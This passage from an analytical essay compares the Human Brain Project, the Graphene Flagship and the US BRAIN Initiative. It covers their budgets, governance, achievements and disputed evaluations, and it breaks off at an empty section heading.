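The atlas is the project's clearest success, and even the project's critics praise it. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned the slices. They marked where the arrangement of cells changes, since these borders often separate areas with different functions, then reassembled the slices into a three-dimensional model.

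The borders between brain areas vary from person to person, so the maps give probabilities. If a point fell inside an area in seven of ten brains, the map gives that point a 70 percent chance of belonging to the area. The atlas has more than 200 such maps. Researchers have linked them to data on gene activity, on the receptors that respond to chemical signals, and on fibre connections in 78 living people.

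The finer borders can change what a study finds. One team compared the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, in scans of 73 people with major depression and 73 healthy people. The cell maps divide the pole into two areas, and the inner one on the left distinguished the groups best. A researcher who relied on the brain's visible folds would have treated the pole as one region and might have missed this. Scientific American also reports that the project's scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas that contribute to memory, language, attention and music processing.

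The atlas also includes BigBrain, a model of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. Amunts and her colleagues published it in June 2013, a few months before the Human Brain Project began. The project deserves credit for connecting BigBrain to other data and making it easier to use, but not for the original model.

### Computers built on the pattern of neurons

One argument for neuromorphic computers is that ordinary computers simulate the brain too slowly. According to Pipa and colleagues, a supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual neurons. At five minutes per simulated second, a day of brain activity would take 300 days to simulate, which rules out most research on learning and development.

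A neuromorphic machine has many small units that work in parallel and send each other brief pulses, as neurons do. The project supported two of them:

| Machine | How it works | Speed | Time to simulate one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (Manchester) | A large number of simple digital processors exchange pulses | Same as a living brain | One day |
| BrainScaleS (Heidelberg) | Analogue circuits physically imitate the electrical behaviour of neurons | About 10,000 times faster | About 9 seconds |

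SpiNNaker's steady real-time pace suits robots, which have to react to events as they happen. BrainScaleS is more useful for compressing long periods of learning into a short experiment.

Both machines came out of earlier projects. The Human Brain Project paid for much of the software that let outside researchers use them and helped to develop a second generation of chips. The panel considered the software the project's main achievement in this field. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, now sells the newer SpiNNaker technology and has run pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon.

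In 2020 SpiNNaker became the first machine to simulate a standard model of a small piece of cortex in real time. Groups using supercomputers and graphics chips later matched its speed with newer hardware. SpiNNaker's result was impressive given the age of its hardware, but brain-like hardware was evidently not needed to reach that speed. The advantage of such hardware may be more in its lower energy use.

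### The virtual epilepsy patient

The project came closest to medicine with a digital twin for people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about 30 percent of patients, according to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*. Some of these patients can have surgery on the epileptogenic zone, the tissue that must be removed for the seizures to stop. No test measures this zone directly, so doctors have to infer it from scans, symptoms and electrical recordings. Overall, only about half of operations end the seizures.

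Jirsa's group in Marseille builds the twin, called the Virtual Epileptic Patient, from the patient's own scans. The scans supply the regions and connections, much as in the ageing example, and each region has equations that can produce a seizure, with a setting for how easily it starts one. Doctors have usually placed electrodes inside the patient's brain to record seizures, and the software searches for the combination of settings that best explains those recordings. The regions with the most excitable settings are the model's estimate of the epileptogenic zone.

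The model could help because electrodes cover only a small part of the brain. A seizure might begin in region A, which has no electrode, and spread to region B, where doctors first detect it. If A is strongly connected to B and the timing fits, the model can identify A as the likelier source.

Such an estimate is difficult to check because nobody knows the true zone in a living patient. In *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by creating 30 simulated patients from the data of 30 real ones. Researchers can test a method on simulated patients because they know where the seizures start. But such a test shows only that the method works if real brains behave like the simulation.

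Some evidence also comes from real operations. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* describes a study that applied the model to past patients. Among those who still had seizures after surgery, an average of 41 percent of the regions the model identified lay outside the tissue the surgeons removed. The share was lower among patients whose seizures had stopped. The model may therefore have identified seizure-causing tissue that the surgeons left behind. But nobody went back to remove that tissue, so the study cannot show that following the model would have cured anyone.

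EPINOV, a clinical trial that began in June 2019, is a much better test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. Researchers randomly assign patients aged 12 to 65 to two groups. Doctors see the model's analysis when planning surgery for the first group but not the second. Everyone knows which group each patient is in, which could influence the surgeons' decisions but should have less effect on whether seizures return.

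The trial recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, according to Scientific American and Physics World, though Pipa and colleagues say 13 hospitals. Although this is large for a surgical trial, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points if the groups are equal and about half of each would normally become free of seizures. The trial might therefore miss a small benefit, though it should detect a large one.

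The trial's results are not out yet. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that recruitment and treatment were complete, but that doctors count patients as seizure-free only after a year without seizures. At a conference in December 2025 he presented "first insights", and his colleague Huifang Wang described two patients. The model predicted that a smaller operation could have stopped one patient's seizures, but that operation was not performed. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* said the evaluation phase was expected to end in late 2026, followed by data analysis. The company developing a commercial version will need further clinical studies before hospitals can use it. In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues still described personalised models of this kind as "largely investigational".

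The Commission's panel (Pipa and colleagues) describes the model's benefits for surgery as "validated through the EPINOV trial", but says in the next sentence that the results are still to come.

### Two verdicts on ten years

The panel's overall judgement was very favourable. It found that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields of brain research and technology, and established a new way of doing neuroscience with digital tools. Because the project's goal was so open-ended, the panel could reach this judgement while also acknowledging that nobody yet fully understands the human brain.

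Frégnac, who had taken part in the project's first phase, was disappointed. He praised the atlases and simulations and the talent of the people who made them, but thought the main ideas in brain science and neuromorphic computing were largely the same as in 2013. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* he also blamed the way the project was run:

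- The project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, when it could have used the administrators its member institutions already had.
- Its leaders had planned to spend 7 to 8 percent of the budget on administration, or €70–80 million if the full billion had arrived. This was as much as they planned for theoretical neuroscience.
- Job contracts were shorter on average than under ordinary research grants, despite the ten-year programme. French institutions limited postdoctoral researchers to two years, for fear of having to offer them permanent posts.
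- The Commission kept replacing its reviewers and the project kept revising its objectives, so nobody could follow its progress by one consistent standard.

The complaint about contracts is probably the most serious, because the main reason for a ten-year programme is to let people work on something for ten years. Frégnac gives no figures for it, though. His administrative percentage does not sound extravagant for a consortium of more than a hundred institutions, but it excludes the overheads each institution took from its own share, and he could not find out the true total.

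Neither verdict is independent in the ordinary sense. The five panel members came from outside the project, but all had taken part in earlier reviews of it, so they were partly judging work they had helped to steer. Commission officials assisted them, and they relied heavily on the project's own reports. The interviewees they name all came from inside the consortium. One of them, Amunts, later welcomed the assessment in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* as recognition "from the outside".

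Frégnac had coordinated the biology in earlier European projects of the same type and had been criticising this one since 2014. He acknowledges that he chose to focus on disappointments, did not evaluate individual results and had never used the platforms. He is therefore a poor judge of whether EBRAINS is useful, but is better placed to say whether the project changed how neuroscientists think.

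The panel's detailed chapters are more convincing than its summary because they include findings unwelcome to its sponsors. The panel found that the research on brain-inspired AI was fragmented and that few of its products were available in EBRAINS. It also could not see how the robotics work related to EBRAINS. Some of the research on cognition, such as studies of personality and kidney disease, had no clear connection with the project's goals even near the end.

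Other scientists were similarly divided. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, thought EBRAINS was a valuable tool and that similar platforms elsewhere lacked its scale. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen who left after signing the 2014 letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work.

Much of this disagreement is about what the project was for. The panel judged it mainly against the aim of building an infrastructure, and by that standard it succeeded, because EBRAINS exists and anyone can sign up for it. Frégnac judged it against the hope of a theory connecting cells to thought, and the panel's own highlights, mostly atlases, datasets, software, models and chips, support his judgement. Neither side can yet support the claim that the project was "transformative". The atlas's most detailed model, both neuromorphic machines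 and The Virtual Brain, whose concept dates from 2008, were started before the project. Its contribution was largely to develop them, connect them and open them to others. That work is useful, but the panel did not estimate how much of it would have happened without the project.

### What it cost, and who pays for EBRAINS

The two main accounts of the project's budget differ by about €200 million on the EU's contribution. Scientific American reports that the EU provided €406 million of the €607 million the project received. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding.

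The first version is almost certainly right. The Commission grants in the project's 2015 schedule for the phases up to September 2023 add up to €381 million. The EU also contributed €25 million of the €50 million for supercomputing in 2018, which brings the total to exactly €406 million.

The project received about three-fifths of the advertised €1 billion. The EU paid all it had planned except a final €100 million grant that would have started in October 2023. The larger shortfall came from other funders, who contributed only about €200 million of the €500 million expected from them.

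In March 2023, six months before the project ended, the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. Frégnac says the people behind EBRAINS had again asked for several dozen administrative posts and did not get them. The Commission reopened the call in June after negotiating with the project, and in January 2024 launched EBRAINS 2.0 with €38 million to develop the services until 2026.

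This is about €13 million a year, roughly a third of the EU's annual spending on the Human Brain Project. EBRAINS has been on the European roadmap for research infrastructures since 2021, which marks it as a priority for governments but does not guarantee it a budget. The panel wanted more public money for EBRAINS and expected it to start attracting private investment too, which would require making it easier to use. Once the current grant ends, EBRAINS will need new support from the EU, national governments or paying customers to continue on the same scale.

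## The Graphene Flagship, funded by the same scheme

The Graphene Flagship won the same contest as the Human Brain Project and began in the same month, with the same duration and nominal budget. The EU spent €401 million on it, almost exactly what it spent on the brain project. Yet physicists did not revolt against it, and its director says it delivered more than anyone had a right to expect. The two Flagships are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of programmes this size, though they differed in more than one way.

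Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with the atoms arranged in a honeycomb. It is flexible, transparent and about 100 times stronger than steel, and it conducts heat and electricity very well. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov first isolated it in Manchester in 2004 by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, and won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

### An aim that came apart into pieces

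The Flagship aimed to take graphene from the laboratory to the market. Taken literally, this aim has no more of an endpoint than understanding the brain, because nobody said how many products would be enough. But managers could divide the work into steps. Jari Kinaret, the physicist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who directed the Flagship, told Physics Today (2013) that someone has to produce the material, someone has to make components from it, and someone has to build the components into systems such as cars and aeroplanes.

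Each step has its own test. To make a graphene water filter, for example, engineers need to know whether a factory can produce the material at a consistent quality, whether a membrane containing it removes pesticides, and whether the finished cartridge works under a kitchen sink.

Managers could also track each application separately using technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where researchers have only observed a basic principle, to 9, where a product works in normal use. Kinaret (2016), in *GRAPHENE update*, put touch screens at level 7, batteries at 6, anti-corrosion coatings at 4 and data transmission at 3. If one application failed, the others could still succeed. An airline can use a graphene air filter even if nobody ever makes a good graphene transistor, whereas the parts of a simulated brain were supposed to work together.

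The scale measures only whether a technology works, not whether anyone will buy it. Touch screens had one of the highest ratings in 2016, but graphene has since struggled to compete with indium tin oxide, the transparent conductor that screens already use.

### What the Flagship promised and delivered

The Flagship's 2013 agreement with the Commission contained 106 specific promises in eleven fields. Graphene Flagship's *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration*, its closing report, gives the final tally:

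| Type of promise | Made in 2013 | Met by 2023 | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical objectives | 77 | 67 | 87% |
| Systems-level targets, mostly for particular applications | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Total | 106 | 84 | 79% |

In the Graphene Flagship's *Chalmers steers Europe's major graphene venture to success* (2023), Kinaret said that the project had kept all its scientific promises and 60 to 70 percent of those about applications. But according to the closing report, it missed ten of its scientific objectives and met just under 60 percent of those for applications.

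A bigger weakness than this small discrepancy is that the tally relied on subproject leaders' assessments of their own work, and not all of them contributed. Still, the Flagship at least had a list of objectives to assess. Nobody could draw up a comparable tally for the Human Brain Project because it kept revising its objectives.

By the end of 2023 the Flagship had also produced more than 5,400 papers, 387 patent applications (84 granted) and 108 products. It counted 20 spin-off companies, which had raised about €170 million from private investors. The European Commission's *Graphene Flagship 10 years assessment* repeats both figures. But in September 2023 Kinaret had told reporters that there were 17 spin-offs, which had raised €130 million, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). All 20 companies on the later list date from 2022 or earlier, so the Flagship probably counted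 more generously the second time.

The products and prototypes vary widely. ABB, a Swedish-Swiss engineering company, worked with two start-ups on a circuit breaker for electricity grids, in which a mixture of metal and graphene replaces grease that engineers would have to renew. Inbrain Neuroelectronics, a spin-off from Barcelona, is developing soft graphene electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. The Flagship also built what it called a solar farm on Crete. It was a useful outdoor test of a new kind of solar cell, but its peak output was just over 250 watts, less than that of one ordinary rooftop panel.

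### Who ran it, and where the money went

According to *The Graphene Flagship* (Sedgemore, 2014), the executive board at first consisted of the director, the leaders of all the subprojects and four members elected every year by the partner institutions. A leader whose subproject was under threat would therefore have had a seat on the board. Stanislas Dehaene had no such seat when the Human Brain Project's executives dropped his subproject on cognition.

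The arrangement lasted until 2016. By then the Flagship had about 150 partners, and it moved to a board of an eight-person management panel and ten elected members (Graphene Flagship, 2016). Most subproject leaders lost their automatic place, but elected members still had a majority.

Kinaret also thought it helped that Chalmers had not been a dominant centre of graphene research. If it had been, he said, the project might have revolved too much around the coordinating university. EPFL, by contrast, already ran Markram's Blue Brain Project.

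Over the decade the Flagship moved money away from basic research and towards products:

| Phase | EU money (€ million) | Administration and services | Fundamental research | Applied research | Development close to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up, from 2013 | 54 | 10% | 23% | 67% | – |
| Core 1, from 2016 | 89 | 10% | 22% | 68% | – |
| Core 2, from 2018 | 88 | 11% | 16% | 61% | 12% |
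| Core 3, from 2020 | 150 | 11% | 14% | 45% | 30% |

(A separate €20 million paid for a pilot production line that combines graphene with silicon wafers.)

The last column consists largely of "spearhead" projects, which were usually led by companies and had to aim for a working prototype. The Flagship started with six, then chose eleven more from 46 proposals for its final phase. Companies' share of the total budget rose from 14 percent in the ramp-up phase to 31 percent in the last. The Commission encouraged the turn towards industry, and its reviewers commended it when they assessed the first year after the ramp-up, according to Printed Electronics Now's *Graphene Flagship achieves most of its objectives and milestones* (2017).

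The Graphene Flagship spent 10 or 11 percent on "administration and services", more than the 7 to 8 percent that the Human Brain Project's leaders had planned for administration. Frégnac complained about the Human Brain Project's figure, but few people minded the Flagship's. The two categories may not match exactly, since the Flagship's seems to include publicity and help for businesses. Even so, overheads are unlikely to explain why one project did better than the other.

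### How good is the evidence?

The WifOR Institute, a German research firm, estimated in an economic study that €1.4 billion of investment in European graphene research and business would add €5.9 billion to the world's GDP between 2014 and 2030. The EU would gain €3.8 billion of that, along with 38,400 jobs.

The Flagship commissioned this study, and much of the total is a forecast. WifOR worked mainly from the amounts invested and estimates of market share. Research spending supports jobs while it lasts, whether or not the research succeeds, so the figures need to be compared with what the same money would have done in another field. WifOR also expected 60 percent of the European benefit to come from electronics and equipment, where the Flagship had found that progress was slow.

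The Graphene Flagship advertised a "14.5-fold return on the initial investment", a stronger claim than the study made. Dividing the €5.9 billion by the Commission's €400 million gives roughly that figure, but it ignores the other €1 billion invested. Dividing by the full €1.4 billion gives about 4.2, and even that is a ratio of economic activity to spending, not a profit.

The Graphene Flagship (2023) also announced a 30 percent return on investment. Kinaret got this figure by comparing the €130 million that private investors had put into the spin-offs with the Commission's €400 million. Such investment shows that somebody outside the project believed in the technology, but it is not a return. If a spin-off raised €10 million and lost all of it, this method would still record a gain of €10 million.

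The patent figures have a similar problem. Kinaret said the Flagship had done 13 times better per euro than expected, compared with other EU projects. The Commission's benchmark for this kind of research was one patent application per €10 million, and the closing report gives the Flagship's figure as 3.5 for the same amount. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure counted every application and the lower one only the first for each invention. An invention filed in Europe, the United States and Japan would then count as three applications in the higher figure and one in the lower.

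Even 3.5 times the benchmark is less impressive than it seems, because the benchmark covers a scheme for emerging technologies in general. A programme with many manufacturers should file more patents than a typical project in that scheme. Patents are also an indirect measure, and many never earn any money.

Electronics was the main disappointment. Early enthusiasts hoped that graphene would transform the chip industry, but it lacks a bandgap, the property that lets a semiconductor switch off. Graphene transistors are therefore of little use in computers, and much of the electronics work moved to sensors, optical communications and other thin materials that do have a bandgap. Composites, in which manufacturers mix graphene flakes into materials such as plastics and concrete, became the largest application. Companies were already selling graphene sports equipment on a large scale soon after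 the Flagship began, so it deserves little credit for those products.

Kinaret admitted to Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that commercialising electronics had taken longer than expected and that he did not know whether any of the spin-offs had made a profit. Geim told the same magazine that the Flagship's research and new companies had "exceeded any reasonable expectations". Geim is a better judge of graphene than almost anyone, but he also belonged to the community the programme funded.

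Midway through the programme, an outside panel reviewed the graphene and brain projects for the Commission. Its report, *FET Flagships* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017), found that both were producing excellent science but had yet to show that they could support innovation. The panel thought some of the performance indicators were too traditional because they mostly counted ordinary research outputs. It was less happy with the brain project, where the quality of research was more uneven.

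It is hard to tell how much of the graphene research would have happened without the Flagship. European governments were funding it before 2013, and by the Flagship's own count public funders spent about €2 billion on it between 2005 and 2022, about a fifth of it through the Flagship. The other funding also complicates the comparison with the Human Brain Project, which fell well short of its €1 billion target. The Graphene Flagship claims to have passed €1 billion, but its total includes national grants and every EU project with "graphene" in its title or objectives. It acknowledges that this probably overstates the EU's contribution.

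Some of the best evidence that the Flagship made a difference comes from Grafren, a Swedish start-up it did not create. Erik Khranovskyy, who runs Grafren, told Science|Business that most of his suppliers were Flagship spin-offs, and that the Flagship had done most of the work of making and characterising graphene. He also said some early graphene companies had failed within a few years and left investors sceptical for a decade. Ali Shaygan Nia, one of the Flagship's business developers, expected some spin-offs to survive easily but was less sure about others.

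Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU's €1 billion gamble* concluded that there was "still a long way to go". In the article, Kinaret pointed out that the impact of public research can only really be measured 10 or 15 years after a project ends, which here means the mid-2030s.

The programme continues on a smaller scale, as about a dozen separate projects with some €95 million of EU money up to 2027. In its review of 2025, the Graphene Flagship described a period of "opportunity and transition" and still hoped to leave a mature European graphene industry as its legacy. Thirteen years after the launch, graphene is a real business, mostly as an additive that improves existing materials, but it has not yet brought the revolution in electronics that its promoters had in mind in 2013.

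### Why the two Flagships turned out so differently

Frégnac attributes the difference mainly to the kind of goal. He writes that the graphene project was "purely technology-driven" and that its leaders organised it like an industrial project, while the brain project began with a blue-sky ambition to change how people understand the brain. This explanation seems right, though incomplete. Kinaret's team also had 29 application targets, so it could miss 12 and still show 17 successes, whereas Markram's critics had one famous promise to judge him by.

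But the graphene team could write such a list only because physicists already knew enough about the material. By 2013 they had been working with graphene for nine years. They had measured its strength and conductivity, and they knew which existing materials it would have to outperform. Neuroscientists had no wiring diagram of the human brain and no agreed theory of what it was doing. If Markram had tried to write 106 specific promises about simulating a brain, he would have had to guess at most of them.

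Good management of the Graphene Flagship did not make the harder problem, electronics, easy. Composites got to market much faster, although both had the same director, board and funder. A manufacturer can make a composite by adding graphene flakes to a material it already produces, but to make a chip it has to grow near-perfect sheets and fit them into one of the most demanding production processes in the world. As Kinaret put it, a researcher may need ten working prototypes and industry ten million.

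Governance is a better explanation of the revolt than of the results. A broader board would probably have stopped the brain project's executives from dropping cognition, or at least negotiated. The brain project did get a broader board in 2015, and the public fighting died down, but no theory of the brain followed. (The project also became more modest about its goal at around the same time, so even the calm may not be entirely due to the board.)

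The leaders of the two projects, Markram and Kinaret, differed in personality. One neuroscientist told Physics Today in 2013 that part of him would have followed Markram "to the end of Earth" while another part thought Markram was talking nonsense. Kinaret says his own project grew out of a three-minute presentation at a meeting in Brussels. But the graphene team's mission statement also promised to "revolutionise multiple industries", and the contest rewarded such language from every team. Physicists could forgive the exaggeration more easily because the research was useful to them whether or not it transformed any industry.

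The absence of a revolt is weak evidence of success. The Flagship had 232 partners over ten years and more than 200 associated organisations, so many of the people best qualified to criticise it had some stake in it. Two projects are also too few to separate four explanations. The maturity of the field probably mattered most for the results, because it made a checkable goal possible, and governance probably mattered most for the quarrel.

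### The end of the billion-euro Flagships

Carrozza and colleagues had recommended in 2017 that the Commission launch more Flagships, and the Commission began another contest. According to Scientific American's *Europe's Next Big-Budget Science Projects*, it picked six finalists from 16 proposals and gave each €1 million to develop a detailed plan, and up to three winners were to start in 2021. The finalists' subjects included medicine, solar energy, artificial intelligence and cultural heritage.

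In 2019, while the finalists were still at work, the Commission announced that its next research programme, Horizon Europe, would have no new Flagships. Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships* reported that the existing ones would continue. Physik Journal (2019), the magazine of the German Physical Society, noted that the billion-euro format had already been in doubt a year earlier, based on drafts of Horizon Europe, and that the finalists might still get money as "large-scale research initiatives".

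The funding model may have been part of the reason. Carrozza and colleagues had found that linking the Flagships to national research money was harder than expected, and they wanted governments to commit themselves before the Commission chose a topic. The graphene results can't have been the reason, since the Commission's reviewers liked them.

The Commission had already changed its method for the Quantum Flagship, which it announced in 2016. It chose the subject itself and invited teams to compete for projects within it, instead of giving the whole programme to one consortium. In the first round, 140 consortia applied and 20 shared about €130 million. Governments were keen to fund it, and according to Horizons its planned budget grew from €1 billion to €7.5 billion, including national programmes. BATTERY 2030+, a smaller battery research programme, followed the same method without the Flagship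 name.

Horizon Europe also introduced "missions", which Mariana Mazzucato had promoted. In 2018, the Commission first suggested missions such as building Europe's first universal quantum computer and finding cures for childhood cancers. Within weeks, a draft for national governments had made these more general or dropped them, according to Science|Business' *EU governments grapple with research missions and partnerships*. The five missions that the EU adopted in 2021 cover cancer, climate adaptation, cities, soil, and oceans and fresh water. The cities mission has the clearest endpoint, 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030.

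## The US BRAIN Initiative and the case for building tools first

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative on 2 April 2013, six months before the Human Brain Project began. The two projects had much the same open-ended goal, to learn how the activity of brain cells produces thought and behaviour. But the initiative's full name, Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, described a programme for building tools, and none of its leaders promised to simulate a brain. Frégnac wrote that the Human Brain Project's foreign rivals were more technically targeted from the start.

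### The plan of 2014

The NIH asked fifteen scientists, led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome, to turn Obama's announcement into a plan. They held four workshops, published a draft for comment, and delivered their report, *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014.

The group decided to concentrate on circuits, the thousands or millions of connected neurons that carry out a task together. To understand a circuit, it reasoned, researchers must identify the cells, trace their connections, record their activity while an animal is doing something, and then change that activity to see what happens to the behaviour. Doing all of this at once was immensely difficult even for one circuit. The first four of the plan's seven goals were therefore to provide the means for each step:

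- a census of the brain's cell types
- wiring maps, from single synapses up to whole brains
- ways to record from many neurons at once
- ways to switch chosen neurons on or off

The fifth goal covered theory, and the sixth covered research on human patients. The seventh was to combine everything into a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function". This was the purpose of the other six, and like the Human Brain Project's goal, it had no definable endpoint.

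The group wanted the programme to run for ten years from fiscal 2016, with the first five mainly for developing technology and the next five mainly for making discoveries with it. It recommended increasing spending to $400 million a year in the first half and spending $500 million a year in the second, for a total of $4.5 billion (Grens, *BRAIN Initiative Asks for $4.5B*). The group had not done a detailed costing and called its estimates "extremely optimistic".

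They thought it would be "senseless" to choose one set of investigators in advance and recommended open competition. In practice, the NIH publishes a call for a certain kind of tool or study, scientists propose ways to do it, and outside reviewers score the proposals. This is a compromise between directed and investigator-initiated research. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*, the NIH invested about $1.3 billion in more than 700 awards through 2019, or a little under $2 million each. Ten NIH institutes manage the money jointly, which makes it harder for a few people to remove a whole branch of neuroscience, as Markram's executive committee did.

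The planners also expected failures. They wrote that if most proposals succeeded in a predictable way, the programme was not being adventurous enough. By that standard, the Graphene Flagship may have been a little too cautious, since it had an 87 percent success rate on its scientific objectives.

The planners wanted to judge a tool by whether people outside the laboratory that made it were using it. One of their examples was a protein that lights up when calcium enters a neuron, as it does when the neuron fires. Researchers published the first version in 1997. A focused effort of about five years and $10 million led to a much more useful version in 2012, although the basic method had not changed. They wanted to pay for this unglamorous middle stage, and for courses to teach other laboratories how to use the results.

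### Three products anyone can check

Neuroscientists have since produced a census and two wiring maps of the kind the plan described:

| Product | Size | Published | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census of cell types in the mouse brain | About 5,300 types | 2023 | BRAIN Initiative |
| Wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses | 2024 | BRAIN Initiative and British funders; the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supplied the images |
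| Map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses | 2025 | IARPA, with support from the BRAIN Initiative |

The census is the Initiative's clearest success. Researchers measured which genes were active in each of several million cells, then grouped cells with similar patterns. In 2014, *BRAIN 2025* acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed definition of a cell type. They still don't fully agree on one, and the mouse atlas sorts the same cells at four levels of detail, into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes or 5,322 clusters. Like the "finished" genome, the census is complete by a convention, but other laboratories can inspect the convention and use the data. A first draft for the human brain, also from 2023, has more than 3,000 types.

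To make a wiring map, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. For the mouse map, researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, so other scientists can compare a cell's activity with its connections.

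IARPA, the research-funding agency of the US intelligence services, started the mouse project in 2016 because it hoped to find better machine-learning methods by studying cortical circuits. The BRAIN Initiative therefore deserves most of the credit for the census, a good part for the fly and much less for the cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is about one five-hundredth of the whole.

### Why tools are a sensible substitute

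Researchers could describe the census and the maps before making them, and outsiders can now download them and look for errors. Neither is true of "understanding the brain". A funder who asks for a product like the census or the maps has a fair chance of finding out whether it got what it paid for.

Tools can also be useful to scientists who disagree. One group might think that people hold a phone number in mind because certain neurons keep firing, and another that brief changes in the synapses hold it. Both groups need recordings of many neurons while someone is remembering a number. If the neurons go quiet and the person still remembers it, that is evidence against the first theory. Anyone who simulates memory has to build one theory or the other into the equations, but the maker of the recording device doesn't have to choose. This matters most in a young field, where a funder who backs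 one theory will probably back the wrong one.

The tools also keep much of their value even if the grand goal is a century away. The fly map, for example, is useful to someone who only wants to know how flies walk. John Ngai, who has directed the Initiative since 2020, made a similar argument when he defended gathering data without a hypothesis. In the Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, he said that "big science is not always about moonshots", particularly when nobody is sure of the steps towards the goal.

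This is a good defence of the early years, though it assumes that funders can tell which tools the field will need. The planners had already taken a substantial risk by choosing to focus on circuits rather than, say, the chemistry inside each cell. They acknowledged this choice in a section called "The Roads Not Taken", and they wanted the NIH to keep funding other neuroscience separately. If the initiative's money had come from existing neuroscience grants, American researchers might have revolted too.

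### What a finished tool leaves undone

David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, complained in the same Nature article that the Human Brain Project never had a list of "top and reasonable questions to address". Without such a list, toolmakers may build an excellent tool that doesn't quite fit the questions scientists want to answer. For example, a map of synapses leaves out most of the action of neuromodulators, chemicals that can change how strongly neurons affect one another. The American planners wrote that these chemicals can in effect "rewire" a circuit. The wiring diagrams of a hungry fly and a fed one may be nearly identical, so they may not explain why the two flies behave differently.

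The nematode worm that Christof Koch mentioned is a discouraging precedent, because biologists had had its wiring diagram since 1986 but still lacked a complete model.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the worry in 2017 on a system people already understand, a simulated chip from an early home computer that could run three video games. They knew all of its wiring, could record every transistor, and could disable transistors one at a time. Using standard methods from neuroscience, they found transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong from running when disabled, but no transistor has a function specific to that game. The methods never revealed how the chip processed information. Brains differ from chips, and better methods of analysis may well reveal more, but more data would not have helped here because Jonas and Kording already had nearly all of it.

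Outside use has a similar limitation. It is a good test of a microscope, perhaps the best available, but thousands of laboratories can use a microscope without agreeing on what they have seen. By May 2025 the programme had supported 1,791 principal investigators at 266 institutions and produced more than 10,000 publications, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025). These are ordinary proxy indicators. Few American neuroscientists have attacked the programme, perhaps because so many of them have had grants from it.

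The planners' answer was the second phase, which should have begun after fiscal 2020, when scientists would shift their emphasis from making tools to using them together on fundamental questions. Yet *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, an NIH BRAIN Initiative guide that covers the 2025 budget, says that high-priority projects would "continue to focus on platform tools". This is consistent with the plan, which allowed the phases to overlap. But scientists can always improve their tools. In 2014 neuroscientists could record hundreds of neurons at once and hoped to record millions. If they reach millions, they will presumably want to record the rest of the brain's neurons too.

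In August 2026 the NIH announced a programme that sounds closer to the second phase. It offers around $1 million a year to coordinated teams of three to six investigators who study circuits, and gave them 38 days to apply. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) quotes a former grant recipient who called the timetable "crazy". That seems fair, because the programme depends on scientists from different fields working out a joint plan.

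The NIH BRAIN Initiative still aims for a mechanistic understanding of the human brain, which its latest roadmap, *Inventing the Future* (2025), describes as one of the greatest challenges of this generation.

### The promise of cures

*BRAIN 2025* made fairly careful claims about medicine. It described the Initiative as a search for general mechanisms rather than an effort aimed at specific diseases, but expressed hope that knowledge of circuits would lead to treatments. It cited deep brain stimulation, which restores movement in many people with Parkinson's disease by passing current through a damaged circuit.

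Others were less careful. The NIH's original instructions to the group had already mentioned "potentially curing" neurological diseases. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*, a second working group reviewed the programme in 2019 and called its report "From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures". In 2026 Jennifer French, the head of a coalition of patients and scientists, called for more money, arguing that today's research "turns into treatments for tomorrow".

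Some of the Initiative's work may lead to treatments. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot study in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers found patterns of activity associated with traumatic memories in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and programmed implants to detect relevant activity and respond with stimulation. Montojo heads a foundation that supports the Initiative, and a pilot study cannot show that the treatment works. Cost is a larger difficulty. The planners estimated that bringing one new device to regulatory approval might cost $100 million or $200 million, and left this out of their budget because they expected companies and other agencies to share the cost. The Initiative's whole 2025 budget would have paid for between one and three such devices.

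So the programme limited its work to building tools, while the public still heard about cures. This is less risky than Markram's ten-year deadline was, since nobody gave a date for the cures, but voters who expected an Alzheimer's treatment may be disappointed with a cell atlas.

### Who pays once the tool exists

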